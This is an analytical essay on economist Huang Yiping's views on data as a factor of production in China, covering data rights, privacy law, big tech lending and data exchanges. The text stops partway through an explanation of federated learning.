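# Huang Yiping on data ownership, data sharing and privacy in China

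## Who Huang Yiping is and why China counts data as a factor of production

Huang Yiping is a Chinese macroeconomist who works on digital finance and on how China should govern its data. A factor of production is a basic input to making goods and services, such as land, labour or capital. The Chinese Communist Party added data to its list of factors in 2019, and Huang supports the decision. He complains that China produces an enormous amount of data but does too little with it. He also thinks officials cannot fix this just by reusing their rules for land, labour and capital.

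Huang is dean of Peking University's National School of Development and directs the university's Institute of Digital Finance. Since March 2024 he has also sat on the Monetary Policy Committee, which advises China's central bank. He previously served on it from 2015 to 2018, according to his profile on the school's website. In June 2026, *Summer Davos 2026* in Beijing Business Today still introduced him as dean, and *A Rate Cut Is Still Possible This Year* from the Hong Kong China News Agency still introduced him as a committee member. The committee deals with monetary policy, so his views on data are his own, not the bank's.

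Huang trained in agricultural economics and wrote his early papers on grain and state-owned enterprises. He later worked as a chief economist for Asia at Citigroup and then at Barclays. In 2010 he published on distorted factor markets in China, so he was writing about badly priced inputs long before data was counted as one. From about 2016 he also worked on internet finance. His institute uses data from Ant Group, the payments and lending company, to compile an index of how far digital finance reaches across China. In June 2021 his school set up a research team on platforms, according to Peking University's *12-Lecture Series on Platform Economy Begins* (2021). A platform is a company whose online service brings together groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and records what they do.

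### The lecture of 30 December 2022

Huang's main text on data is a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which makes laws between the annual sessions of China's parliament. The committee holds special lectures on topics its members may have to legislate on, and this was the 31st of its five-year term. Huang, then deputy dean, spoke in the Great Hall of the People after the committee had closed its 38th session, with its chairman, Li Zhanshu, presiding (Peking University, *Development and Governance of Digital Economy*, 2023). He spoke as an outside expert whose proposals did not bind the committee, and he asked it for a general "Digital Economy Law".

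When Huang gave the lecture, regulators had spent two years on a campaign against misconduct by platforms, and the leadership had just signalled that it wanted to return to ordinary supervision. Most of the lecture, which the parliament's website published as *Development and Governance of the Digital Economy* (2023), is about that change. Huang gives two examples, data and monopoly, of why rules for the traditional economy do not carry over to the digital one.

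The English text in circulation is a machine translation that gets some of the economics wrong. For example, it calls data "non-competitive" instead of "non-rival", the term economists use. The Chinese text of a talk Huang gave to a forum on the digital economy in March 2023 covers much of the same material, in places more clearly.

### How data joined the list

In a text reprinted in *Vigorously Developing China's Digital Economy* (Fudan University School of Marxism, 2022), Xi Jinping says that at a Politburo study session in 2017 he called for a digital economy with data as its key factor. The party's Central Committee formally recognised data as a factor of production at a plenum, or full meeting, in October 2019. Its decision, as quoted by Wu and Wang (2024) in *Building the Basic Theory of Data as a Factor of Production*, was that the market should judge what labour, capital, land, knowledge,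 technology, management and data each contribute, and that their contribution should determine what they earn. This implies that somebody should receive a return on data, but the quoted passage doesn't specify who.

Huang dates the change to April 2020, when the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a document on factor markets. The plenum had already counted data as a factor of production six months earlier, but in the 2020 document the two bodies listed data alongside land, labour, capital and technology and told officials to speed up building a market for these factors. In December 2022 they issued a policy document on basic rules for data, commonly called the Data Twenty. It became public on 19 December, according to PwC's *Data Opens a New Chapter* (2023), eleven days before Huang's lecture.

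In March 2023 the leadership decided to set up a National Data Administration. On 31 December, seventeen departments, including the new agency, issued an action plan for 2024–2026. They chose twelve sectors to start with and promised more than 300 model uses of data by the end of 2026, as the lawyers Xia, Xie and Wu (2024) report in *Three-Year Action Plan Released*.

That deadline falls this month. The intellectual property office, the National Data Administration and the finance ministry run parallel systems for registering data. China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* calls data trading markets still immature. Artificial intelligence has given the policy a new push. The *Data Factor Development Report* (2025), from the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), describes an urgent need for high-quality specialised data to train Chinese models.

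The official reasoning has changed less. In *Promoting the Healthy Development of the Digital Economy in China* (2022), the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, cites Xi's wish to use the country's "vast data troves" to upgrade traditional industry. Huang reasons similarly. In an interview summarised in Peking University's *Prof. Huang Yiping* (2024), he called the listing of data as a factor of production "pioneering" and contrasted it with the fading growth engines of exports, investment and real estate. Chinese state television also describes China as the first country to list data this way, but being first does not show whether the policy works.

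### What makes data unlike land

Economists call data non-rival because many people can use it at once without using it up. A bank can use an online marketplace's records of its shoppers to judge a borrower while a retailer uses the same records to plan its stock, whereas two farmers cannot both plant the same field. Like Huang, the legal scholar Ran (2026) treats data as non-rival, and in *The Evolution of Property Institutions* concludes from this that a single exclusive owner is the wrong model for data.

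Because data are non-rival, an extra use costs almost nothing, so leaving them idle is a waste. But if everyone could use them for free, few companies would pay to collect them.

It is also unclear who owns these records. The shoppers made the purchases and the marketplace spent money and effort to record them, so both have some claim. Huang used this example in his March 2023 talk. The records are difficult to sell until somebody settles what each claim amounts to. They may also reveal things a shopper would rather keep private, or a firm's commercial secrets, which is seldom a concern when selling steel.

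Data are also hard to sell. Huang considers the most important obstacle to be that buyers know less than sellers. A buyer usually cannot tell beforehand whether a dataset is accurate or useful, and a buyer who has inspected all of it has little reason left to pay. Huang compares data with shares, whose buyers also know less than sellers, but shares are standard products and analysts publish reports on them. In a department store, shoppers can see what the goods are for. Datasets usually have neither advantage, although Huang makes an exception for a few uses such as credit records.

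His lecture also describes data as non-exclusive. This is hard to accept as it stands, because a company can keep others out of its servers quite effectively, and Huang's own account of competition treats data as a possible barrier to new rivals. Most of the policy problem arises because companies can withhold data even though data are non-rival.

### Data in the production function

A production function is an equation that relates an economy's inputs to its output. Huang told the committee that data change this function by amplifying what the other factors contribute and raising total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of inputs. In the March 2023 talk he said more bluntly that data produce nothing on their own but make other activity more efficient, and in this they resemble technology more than land.

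A simple equation may help here. It is an illustration and not Huang's, and the exponents are invented:

Y = A × D^0.05 × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K capital, L labour, D the data in use, and A everything else that affects efficiency. If capital or labour is zero, output is zero, however much data there is. Through the amplifying effect, doubling the data in use raises output by about 3.5% with the same machines and workers, and raises the extra output from one more worker or machine by the same percentage. Because D measures only data in use, a country that used twice the share of its existing data would gain as much as one that produced twice as much data. If two identical firms each hold half of the data, with no overlap, and pool it, each firm's output rises by about 3.5% and neither gives up anything.

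The same equation shows why the 2019 formula of paying each factor by its contribution is hard to apply to data. If each input earned what its last unit adds to output, capital would take 40%, labour 60% and data 5%. That adds up to 105% of output, which is more than there is to distribute. The problem arises because an economy that doubles its output needs twice as much land and machinery but can use the same data.

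A country's land is fixed, its labour force changes slowly, and capital takes years of investment to build up. Huang therefore concludes that data, if used well, give a less developed country another way to catch up. How far they can help depends on the size of their effect (the 0.05 in the illustration), which the lecture does not estimate.

He did offer a calculation by a Peking University team that the digital sector contributed 74.4% of China's growth between 2012 and 2018. The team's definition of the sector includes makers of information technology and the manufacturing and service industries that use it intensively. The figure therefore counts all growth in those industries, whatever caused it, and doesn't isolate the contribution of data.

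Estimates of the digital economy's size depend heavily on how it is defined. CAICT's *China Digital Economy Development Research Report* (2026) puts it at 43.8% of GDP in 2024, while Peking University HSBC Business School's think tank (2026) puts it at 24.5% in 2025. The think tank also estimates that in most industries that have adopted digital technology, the technology crowded out other inputs more than it raised productivity. This seems to conflict with Huang's claim. The finding covers digital technology in general, not data alone, but Huang's amplifying effect should show up there, and in most industries it seems to have been weaker than the crowding out.

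Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Measuring Data Assets in the National Accounts*. They treat data as a kind of capital and find that data, research and computing equipment together accounted for an average of 54.57% of growth in 2020–2022. That figure covers all three kinds of capital, not data alone, and they had to construct their own measure of data because statisticians have not yet settled on one. Wu and Wang suggest giving each industry its own production function, which seems sensible given how much the results vary.

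In a 2024 interview, Huang said that the digital economy matters more for long-run growth than for a short-term recovery. In a September 2026 column for the business magazine Caixin, he wrote that artificial intelligence raises productivity through a complicated process and that an economy does not start growing rapidly as soon as it adopts the technology.

### How much data China produces and uses

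The lecture's case that China wastes its data is that the country produces a lot of it but has a small market for it. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, estimated that the country produced 2.3 zettabytes of data in 2017 and 6.6 in 2021, when it had 9.9% of the world total, the second-largest share of any country. (A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and a terabyte is roughly what a home computer stores.) The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, a state institute, estimated that China's data market was worth about 54.5 billion yuan in 2020, which was 3.1% of the American figure and 17.5% of the Japanese one.

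Newer figures for output are far higher, but they do not continue the old series:

| Year | Data produced in China | Share of world | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.3 ZB | not given | Cyberspace Administration |
| 2021 | 6.6 ZB | 9.9% | Cyberspace Administration |
| 2022 | 8.1 ZB | 10.5% | next report in the same series |
| 2024 | 41 ZB | not given | national data survey |
| 2025 | 52.26 ZB | 27.4% | national data survey |

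The 2022 row is from the *Digital China Development Report (2022)* (2023), and the 2024 row is from Jin (2025), *China to Generate 50 Zettabytes of Data This Year*. Jin reports 25% growth for 2024, which implies about 33 zettabytes in 2023. That would mean output quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, although it grew by 20% to 30% in the other years with a reported rate. The jump almost certainly reflects a change in method rather than in the economy. The National Data Administration began its own survey in 2024. This survey has a firmer basis than most such counts because the statistics bureau approved its rules, the law requires respondents to answer truthfully (National Data Administration, *National Data Resources Survey System* (2025)), and the 2024 round drew on 14,400 valid responses (survey working group, *National Data Resources Survey Report (2024)*). Growth within the newer series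 is probably real, but comparisons between the two series are worthless.

Even an exact count of bytes would be a poor measure of value. *National Data Resources Survey Report Released* (Liu and Wei, 2026) notes that the 2025 output was nearly thirty times what all of China's computing centres can store, which means much of it was never kept there. Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026) reports that system software and artificial intelligence generated 26.92 zettabytes of the output, just over half. *Data as Intellectual Property* (Can Huang, Fan and Song, 2026) cites a figure of 199.48 exabytes for the data used to train and run artificial intelligence in 2025. That amount was up 42.9% on the year before but equal to about 0.4% of the year's output.

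The market figure is even weaker. Huang names the institute behind it but does not say what it counted as a sale, or whether the American and Japanese figures use the same definition. Official figures reported by Qiu (2026) show that companies' sales of data products and services rose by 39.8% in 2025, which suggests that the market is growing fast but does not establish its size. GDN Online (2026) reports an official figure of 6.78 trillion yuan for the "data industry" in 2025. This is over a hundred times Huang's figure for 2020, but it includes software, such as artificial intelligence applications, so the two do not measure the same thing.

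Huang's two numbers show that China trades little data for a country that produces so much, but neither measures how much data it uses. A platform that uses its own records to decide on loans relies heavily on data but sells none, so that use would not appear in the 54.5 billion yuan. It is plausible that China also uses little data, and Shi Jianzhong (2025) shares this impression, writing in *The Legal Construction of Layered Data Rights* that data in China looks massive but gets little use.

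## What personal data do for lending, and how much privacy to protect

Huang knows lending better than any other use of data, and his research on it is his best evidence that personal data are worth using. He studies big tech credit, which is lending by a technology company or its affiliate based on data from the company's platform. His co-author Leonardo Gambacorta put such lending at $572 billion worldwide in 2019 in *Financial inclusion and monetary transmission* (2021).

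A lender to small businesses needs to tell good borrowers from bad ones and get the money back. Banks usually deal with both problems by asking for collateral, which is property they can take if the loan is not repaid. Many small Chinese businesses have neither property to pledge nor proper accounts. Huang told the legislators that online banks can serve these businesses by using the records the businesses leave on platforms.

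### From sales records to a loan

Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Data vs collateral*, describe how this works at MYbank, an online bank that Ant Group set up in 2015 to lend to small firms. For a noodle shop that has never borrowed, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The shop puts up a QR code and customers pay by scanning it with Alipay, Ant's payment app. Ant now has a dated record of each of these sales. If the owner also sells on Taobao, the online marketplace of Ant's affiliate Alibaba, there are orders, unpaid bills and customer reviews as well.
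2. Ant adds what it knows about the owner, since a small shop's finances are hard to separate from its owner's. It estimates the owner's income from the money that goes into the owner's Alipay wallet.
3. Ant calculates a "network score", which measures how central the user is in the web of payments, investments and social contacts on Alipay.
4. A machine-learning model combines all this into a credit score. Ant claims to use more than 1,000 data series per applicant. Applying takes three minutes, approval takes one second, and no employee is involved.
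5. After paying out the loan, MYbank can follow the shop's sales almost in real time and adjust the score.
6. If the borrower sells through the marketplace, the lender can take repayments directly out of the sales revenue. It can also threaten a defaulter with a lower rating or with exclusion from the platform.

The last step depends more on power over the borrower than on information. A bank with a perfect copy of Ant's records still could not remove a borrower from Taobao. In *A discussion of Data vs. Collateral*, the finance scholar Wei Jiang (2021) asks how to test separately whether data help lenders choose borrowers and whether data help them enforce repayment. Gambacorta and his co-authors do not separate these effects, which matters a good deal for the argument about privacy below.

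### Do data replace collateral?

The study uses a random sample of more than 2 million firms and covers January 2017 to April 2019. Most of the firms had credit only from Ant, although the abstract describes them as having credit from both Ant and traditional banks. About 47,000 also had secured bank loans, which require collateral, and about 120,000 had unsecured ones.

Gambacorta and colleagues wanted to know what each kind of credit responds to. Their main equation, slightly simplified, is:

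ln(credit) = a × ln(sales) + b × ln(network score) + c × ln(local house prices) + d × ln(local GDP) + firm effect + month effect

The firm effect absorbs everything about a firm that stays the same, so the estimates come from comparing each firm with itself over time. The month effect absorbs nationwide changes. Because credit and house prices are both in logarithms, c is the percentage change in credit when house prices rise by 1%.

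If house prices fall by 10%, credit is multiplied by 0.9 to the power c. The table gives the estimates and the result ("n.s." marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero).

| | Ant credit | Unsecured bank credit | Secured bank credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loan, yuan | 6,900 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Response to 1% higher house prices | 0.002% (n.s.) | 0.212% | 0.591% |
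| Response to 1% higher local GDP | 0.046% | 0.144% | −0.002% (n.s.) |
| Response to 1% higher sales | 0.046% | 0.004% | 0.003% (n.s.) |
| Response to 1% higher network score | 0.567% | 0.016% (n.s.) | −0.039% (n.s.) |
| **Change if house prices fall 10%** | **−0.02%** | **−2.2%** | **−6.0%** |
| The same on the median loan, yuan | −1 | −1,300 | −18,000 |

The margins of error are fairly wide. The 95% range for secured credit is a fall of about 3% to 9%. For Ant credit, it is between a fall of 0.8% and a rise of 0.8%, so even the largest fall in that range is small. The data end before China's property slump began in 2021, so the example isn't a forecast of what would happen in a crash.

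House prices might move together with credit for reasons other than collateral, such as local demand, which could push up both. The authors therefore also isolate the part of price changes that comes from local governments' land releases, interacted with the national mortgage rate. Secured credit still responds to house prices (0.605), and Ant credit still does not.

Firms that borrow from Ant may also differ from firms that borrow from banks. The banking economist Thorsten Beck suspects something similar in *Data vs. Collateral*, his comments on the study, where he suggests that Ant credit may be stable only because its borrowers have steadier business. The study partly addresses this by also comparing the two kinds of loan within the same firms. There, a 1% rise in house prices goes with 0.572% more secured credit and no significant change in Ant credit. This difference between Ant credit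 and secured loans holds in every version of the comparison. The difference between Ant credit and unsecured bank credit is less robust. It is only weakly significant in the basic same-firm comparison and disappears with controls for everything that happens in a city in a given month, though it returns, larger, under the strictest controls. Firms with both kinds of credit are a small minority of the sample, so Beck's doubt remains open for the rest.

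Ant's lending does not seem to follow house prices the way mortgage-style lending does. Collateral tends to amplify booms and busts, because firms can borrow more when house prices rise and less when they fall. Economists call this the financial accelerator. Lending based on data instead of collateral should weaken it, but with a median loan of 6,900 yuan, the effect on the whole economy depends on how large such lending becomes. A drawback is that central banks rely partly on the same channel to transmit interest rate changes to the economy.

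Lending on data instead of collateral also shifts the risk from house prices to sales. One MYbank product lends to Taobao sellers against their orders and unpaid bills, and for that product a 10% fall in sales is associated with a 6% fall in credit. This is as large as the response of secured bank credit to a 10% fall in house prices, and it reduces sellers' credit when their sales are already falling. In the abstract of the journal version of *Data versus Collateral*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2023) add that wider use of big tech credit could make lending react more to firms' business activity.

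It is hard to say how much of this reaction is Ant's doing. Jiang points out that the sample contains only firms that already had credit, and that the amount borrowed reflects what firms want as well as what the lender offers. One of the authors' own results supports this concern. When they measure the credit lines MYbank granted instead of the amounts firms drew, doubling sales raises the line by only about 0.03%. The network score still affects the line, with a response of 0.205. So firms with higher sales seem mostly to have chosen to borrow more, at least among the roughly one-fifth of contracts that are credit lines.

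Huang's broader claim is that data let lenders serve people whom banks turn away. The biggest gap in his evidence, as Jiang notes, is that the study does not show whether Ant lent to firms that banks had rejected for lack of collateral. It does not report defaults either. Other research that the authors cite provides some of the missing evidence. Hau and colleagues found in 2018 that online credit in China reached firms with lower credit scores. Frost and colleagues found that an Argentine marketplace's scoring methods predicted losses better than credit bureau ratings did. Together these findings make Huang's claim plausible, but his own study does not establish it.

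### Ant's data and Huang's seat on its board

Two of the study's five authors, Li and Chen, worked at Ant and disclosed this. The authors ran their calculations at Ant's headquarters and the data never left, so an outsider cannot repeat the work without the company's permission. The authors say Ant ensured that the raw data stayed confidential but did not influence the study's content.

Huang also had a connection with the company. Caixin Global's *Ant Group Loses Two Key Executives as IPO Looms, Sources Say* (2020) reported on 25 August 2020 that he had joined Ant's board as one of three new independent directors. He joined more than a year after the period the data cover and only weeks before the Bank for International Settlements published the working paper in September 2020. An undated profile from Peking University's Institute of Digital Finance, *Yiping Huang*, lists the post. gmt8press'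 *Bai Zhongen, He Xiaopeng, and Zeng Shunfu appointed as independent directors* (2026) names all five independent directors on the new board, and he is not among them, so he had left by June 2026.

In the working paper, Gambacorta and colleagues deny having any "relevant or material financial interests" connected with the study. Gambacorta repeated the denial in July 2021, naming Huang, who had joined Ant's board eleven months earlier. Neither statement mentions the directorship. There is no evidence that it affected the results, but a reader judging research on Ant would want to know about it.

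### Huang's position on privacy

Huang told the legislators that weak privacy protection was one of several things that had helped China's digital economy grow, along with a huge population and a home market largely closed to foreign competition. Weak protection gave companies a lot of room to experiment, but many of them violated people's rights through illegal data collection and leaks. He says one aim of the 2020–2022 regulatory campaign was to end these abuses.

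In the lecture, Huang says that too little privacy protection harms people and can even put the economy at risk, while too much can make big data analysis impossible. He calls striking a balance between the two an important policy problem, but does not say how much protection would be right.

He had said much the same a year earlier, at a finance summit on 16 December 2021. The English version of the talk, *Our strategy for developing a new level of financial management* (Huang, 2021), is a poor machine translation, so only its general sense is reliable. The Chinese title means "Three Thoughts on Developing Inclusive Digital Finance at a New Stage". Huang argues that policy should protect privacy but leave enough room for data analysis to work. He adds that many people treat Europe's very strict rules as the model, although those rules make digital finance hard to develop. In his view, China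 had been too loose and was right to tighten.

### What Chinese law requires

By then China had already tightened its privacy rules a great deal. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. A company now needs a legal ground, usually the person's consent, before it handles personal information. It must have a clear purpose and collect only the data needed for that purpose. It may not refuse a service because someone withholds consent, unless the service cannot work without the data. People can ask to see, copy, correct or delete the data a company holds on them.

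Several rules directly affect lending. Financial account details count as sensitive information, and a company that relies on consent to use them must obtain that consent separately and show a specific need. People seriously affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by a machine. This could cause trouble for loans that no employee reviews. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's revenue.

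This complicates Huang's contrast with Europe. The European regulation lets companies process some data without consent when they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's. The Chinese law has no such general ground, and its maximum fine is a larger share of revenue than Europe's 4%. China's rules are therefore stricter in some respects. Enforcement may differ, but Huang's remark in December 2021 was about how strict the rules are.

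He also gave no figures for the claim that the rules held Europe's digital finance back. Gambacorta and colleagues cite research that offers another explanation. Cornelli and colleagues found more lending by technology companies and other online lenders where banks charge higher mark-ups, have fewer branches and face looser regulation. European borrowers may have needed such lenders less. Privacy rules could still have played a part, but the fact that Europe has less of this lending doesn't show that they did.

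### How much lending does privacy cost?

Six weeks before Huang's talk, Yi (2021), then governor of the central bank, argued in *Speech* for stronger protection. He said that some big technology companies had collected data without permission or misused them, and that the central bank was cracking down on terms that forced customers to hand over personal information to get financial services. He called the European regulation a useful reference for other economies. But he said that the ultimate purpose of protecting data is to promote their proper use.

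Huang and Yi both want data used and abuses stopped, so they are closer than the contrast over Europe suggests. But Huang describes a trade-off between protecting data and analysing it, whereas Yi thinks protection is partly what makes the use of data possible. Yi could well be right over some range of protection levels, since people who expect leaks have good reason to withhold their records.

Using personal data for lending conflicts with protecting privacy over how much a lender may collect. Yi wanted financial institutions to keep to "minimum necessity". But a lender with 1,000 data series per applicant does not know in advance which ones are necessary, and machine learning is appealing partly because it finds useful patterns nobody expected. A strict reading of the rule would prevent lenders from looking for those patterns.

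The obvious way to settle this is to remove some of the data and measure how much worse the score predicts default. Social contacts would be a good place to begin, because they go into the network score and involve friends and customers who never applied for a loan. If sales and repayment records alone predict default nearly as well, leaving out social contacts would reduce lending very little. Gambacorta and colleagues do not try this. They show that credit moves with the network score, which is unsurprising because MYbank uses the score to set credit. Their study therefore cannot show how much a particular privacy rule would reduce lending.

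Jiang's question about enforcement also affects how much privacy to protect. If borrowers repay mainly because the platform can take the money out of their sales or exclude them, the lender needs much less personal information than Huang's argument implies, and privacy rules would do less harm than he fears. His case is stronger if the data are valuable for choosing borrowers.

Giving lenders more information may not always help borrowers, either. Beck warns that financial institutions can use detailed data to exploit customers' mistakes and to charge different people different prices. Jiang cites a model by He, Huang and Zhou (not Huang Yiping) in which borrowers own their data. In that model, sharing data can leave every borrower worse off if it gives online lenders too great an advantage. This can happen even when borrowers are free to refuse, because lenders treat a refusal as a bad sign.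 Limiting what lenders may see could then help borrowers as a group, a possibility that a simple trade-off between privacy and efficiency leaves out.

### The state's access to personal data

Critics of the Chinese law object that it restrains companies more than the state, and its text supports them. The law covers state bodies and requires them to stay within their legal powers. But they do not need consent for data that their duties require, and they do not have to tell the person if doing so would interfere with those duties. When they break the rules, a superior body orders them to correct the problem and may discipline the officials responsible, but they do not face the fines that companies do. The Data Security Law, also from 2021, requires companies to cooperate when the police or security agencies request data for criminal or national security cases. The agencies must first get approval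 from within the state.

In the passages on privacy and data in his December 2021 lecture, Huang treats companies as the threat and the government as the regulator. He welcomes platforms' help with digital government and with "city brains", systems that run city services on large amounts of data, but does not discuss what officials should be barred from seeing. That may be because he was speaking to a legislature about how to regulate companies. Still, the records that let a lender assess a noodle shop also show whom its owner pays and knows, and the lender must hand them over when the security agencies make a lawful request. Huang leaves out this drawback of collecting the records when he weighs privacy against efficiency.

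## Who may hold, trade and profit from data

Huang told the legislators that the rules for any factor of production rest on two principles, clear ownership and fair trade. He thinks both apply to data, but not in the form that works for land. Several parties help create a record, and how much each one matters depends on the use, so an official cannot simply register one owner. Fair trade is difficult mainly because buyers know less than sellers.

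### Three rights in place of one owner

Huang endorses the solution in the Data Twenty, formally the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Constructing a Basic System for Data* (2022). Its drafters set aside the question of who owns data and separated three rights that different parties can have over the same records:

- holding data, which includes controlling who gets access to them
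- processing and using them
- marketing products made from them

Huang considers this separation perhaps the most noteworthy part of the policy. It would let a bank buy the right to use a marketplace's sales records without gaining the right to resell them, and the marketplace would keep the records.

The rules also differ for public, company and personal data. Public data come from government bodies and organisations that provide public services. Departments should share these data rather than keep them to themselves. Use for public welfare can be free, while businesses may have to pay a government-guided price.

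Companies may hold, use and earn money from data they collect in their business, as long as the data involve no personal information or public interest. Government agencies can obtain such data for their official duties but must limit how they use the data. Companies may handle personal data only in ways the person has agreed to, and they may not rely on blanket or forced consent. The drafters also suggest having trustees supervise companies on individuals' behalf.

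All this is policy and not yet law. Much of the text consists of instructions to "explore" or "promote" something, which a company cannot enforce in court.

### What this means for one online order

Suppose a customer buys a rice cooker from a small shop on an online marketplace. The record contains the customer's name and address, the product, the price and the time. Under the Data Twenty, the parties could do roughly the following:

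| Party | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Customer | Get a copy of the data and move it elsewhere; refuse blanket consent |
| Merchant | Get a copy of data it generated and move it elsewhere; use and earn from business data it collects itself |
| Platform | Hold the record and control access; use it within the customer's consent; sell products such as a report on cooker sales by city |

The document's article on company data covers only data without personal information, and this record includes an address. Another article protects the income of anyone who lawfully acquires and processes data, so the platform can probably still earn from the record. Removing the name and address would help, but the document sets no standard for how thorough the removal has to be.

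It is also unclear whose data the order is. People and firms may copy and transfer the data "they generate", but the customer and the shop generated this record together. If the shop takes its order history to a rival marketplace, it takes its customers' addresses too. The platform also has a right to "independent control" over the data it holds, and the drafters don't say whether it can use that right to stop the shop from leaving with its records.

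### Should data be property?

Wang Liming (2023), a law professor at Renmin University, wants the legislature to settle such questions. In *How to Confirm Rights in Data*, he proposes protecting both the sources of data (here the customer and the shop) and the processor (the platform), but giving property rights only to the processor. The sources' existing rights would take priority over the processor's. The customer would keep the rights that privacy law already grants. The shop could look up, copy and correct its data, but would need a good reason to take them elsewhere. A large merchant with its own data system would also count as a processor.

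Wang argues mainly from incentives, since processors spend money and labour on collecting data and buyers hesitate when they can't tell whether the seller has the right to sell it. Courts currently protect company data mostly through unfair competition law, which in his view applies only between competitors and leaves judges too much discretion. He would let processors hold, use, profit from and dispose of data, including by pledging it as collateral for a loan. He would give shoppers no property rights in the data, arguing that they put in no extra labour and that millions of small claims would make it unusable. Fair use exceptions and antitrust law would limit what processors could withhold.

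Zhou Hanhua (2023), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks property rights would obstruct the use of data. His *Misconceptions about Confirming Data Rights* draws on a distinction from American legal theory. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must first agree a price with the holder. Under a liability rule, they can take it and afterwards pay compensation set by an outsider. Property rules work well when bargaining is easy, but large datasets have blurred boundaries and many contributors, so Zhou considers only liability rules suitable for them.

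Zhou fears what legal scholars call the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource goes unused because too many parties can block its use. If a project needs data from 20 holders and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is only about 36%. Zhou also points to the European Commission, which suggested a property right for "data producers" in 2017 and dropped it after wide opposition, including from industry.

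Part of Zhou's argument weakens his case against property rights, though. He says China doesn't need a property right in data because its law already protects company data more strongly than a liability rule would. In a dispute between the social network Weibo and the app Maimai, the court required anyone taking Weibo's data to get consent from the users, then from Weibo's owner, and then from the users again. The platform can therefore already block others from taking its data, so if blocking is the problem, refusing to create property rights leaves much of it in place.

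This objection also applies less to Wang's proposal than to schemes that give every shopper a share, since each record would have few owners. The problem would return when somebody wants to combine data from many companies, and data's value often comes from combining it.

The Data Twenty is worded loosely enough that Zhou and Wang can both say it supports their view. Zhou reads its three rights as equal rights to use data and thinks the theoretical dispute can now stop. Wang, writing later the same year, reads them as the outline of a property system.

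Ding Xiaodong (2023), also at Renmin University, rejects property rights in data for both individuals and companies in *Fair Use of Data*. He cites a price of $0.0005 for basic facts about a person, such as age, sex and location, and usually less than $1 for even a very detailed profile. The value comes from combining millions of records, and nobody can say how much each one adds.

Ding would regulate what companies do with data instead. Competition law would deal with dominant platforms that mistreat merchants, and companies would owe individuals a duty of care. Merchants would get limited access to data already public on the platform. For example, the rice cooker shop could copy its public reviews. But if the shop had promised not to move them to a rival, the marketplace could still sue for breach of contract unless it had monopoly power.

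In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a model of a whole economy to study how data sharing depends on whether companies or consumers first own the data. Companies that own data hoard some, because selling data to others makes them more likely to be replaced by a rival. They also care too little about customers' privacy. Consumers have no business to defend, so they sell to many companies and hold data back only to protect their privacy. Consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome, but this depends on consumers being able to sell their data at little cost to themselves, which Zhou and Ding have good reasons to doubt.

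Zhu Dandan, Zheng Zhijie and colleagues (2025) build a related model in *Initial Allocation of Data Property Rights*. It is based on the Data Twenty's principle that those who invest and contribute should benefit. Households get part of the data from each sale, companies get the rest, and both can sell their data through intermediaries. Households charge more the more they value privacy. Other things equal, they charge N times as much to release data to all N companies as to release it to one.

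A company's loss from selling data rises in proportion to the value of the whole company and to the square of the share of data it sells, so doubling the share quadruples the loss. The first allocation matters because households and companies hold data back for different reasons.

One result supports Huang's case for wider use of data. When an economy has very many companies, the benefit each gets from its own records is negligible compared with the benefit it gets from everyone's pooled records. This follows partly from the assumption that the pool is useful to every company, which is doubtful for businesses as different as a steel mill and a noodle shop.

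Huang falls between Wang and Ding. He supports the principle of clear data rights and accepts that platforms deserve a return on their investment, but he does not ask the legislature to make anyone the full owner of data. His advice on trade relies more on contracts than on legal title, so in practice he is probably closer to Ding.

### Why the exchanges did little business

A data exchange is an organised marketplace for data or data products. China had set up nearly 40 of them by the time of the lecture, and Huang described their business as disappointing. He suspected the main reason was that buyers lacked information.

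He therefore advised the government to support sales outside the exchanges first. Companies can sell data directly to each other or through data vendors, who act as brokers. Either way, someone matches what the buyer needs with what the seller has. Once conditions are right, officials could encourage this trade to move onto the exchanges. The Data Twenty allows this, since it permits trade both on and off the exchanges and calls for strict control over the number of exchanges.

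In *The Platform Paradigm for Data Value Realization*, Zhang Lifeng and Tian Xiaochun (2026) of the State Information Center are more pessimistic about exchanges. They blame transaction costs, meaning everything a deal costs on top of the price. The seller has to prove its right to sell, and the buyer has to check the data's quality. They must then agree on a price when neither knows what the data will be worth to the buyer. Afterwards, the seller can hardly tell whether the buyer has made copies. Huang's explanation covers the cost of checking quality and some of the difficulty of agreeing on a price. Official registration reduces the cost of proving rights, but registrars mostly check paperwork.

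Zhang and Tian argue that large platforms avoid most of these costs by using data inside their own services. For example, a restaurant gets more orders through marketing tools based on its order data, rather than selling the data to a delivery platform, and the platform takes a share of the extra sales. They conclude that this model has replaced the general exchange as the efficient one, whereas Huang expects trade to move onto exchanges eventually.

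The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exchanges, which have the harder task. A platform can use its own data well without helping a hospital or a rival that needs them. Zhang and Tian acknowledge the risk of monopoly and of data locked up inside platforms. They also describe a working data market, the one for satellite images. The operator clearly made the images, and buyers can judge them by resolution and other technical measures. This fits Huang's diagnosis well, since trade works where buyers know what they are getting.

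### How data can be "usable but not visible"

The Data Twenty encourages public bodies to keep raw data on their own systems and give outsiders only models, verification results or similar services. Huang repeated this rule, which Chinese officials summarise as "usable but not visible". Companies use the same methods for private data.

The simplest method is a question and an answer. A bank asks the tax office whether a shop's declared sales exceed 500,000 yuan, and gets back only "yes" or "no". A more ambitious one is federated learning, which trains a single model on records kept in several places:

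1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every data holder.
2. Each holder trains it on its own records, on its own computers.
3. Each sends back the adjusted numbers inside the model, called parameters, and keeps the records.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving more weight to holders with more records, and starts another round.

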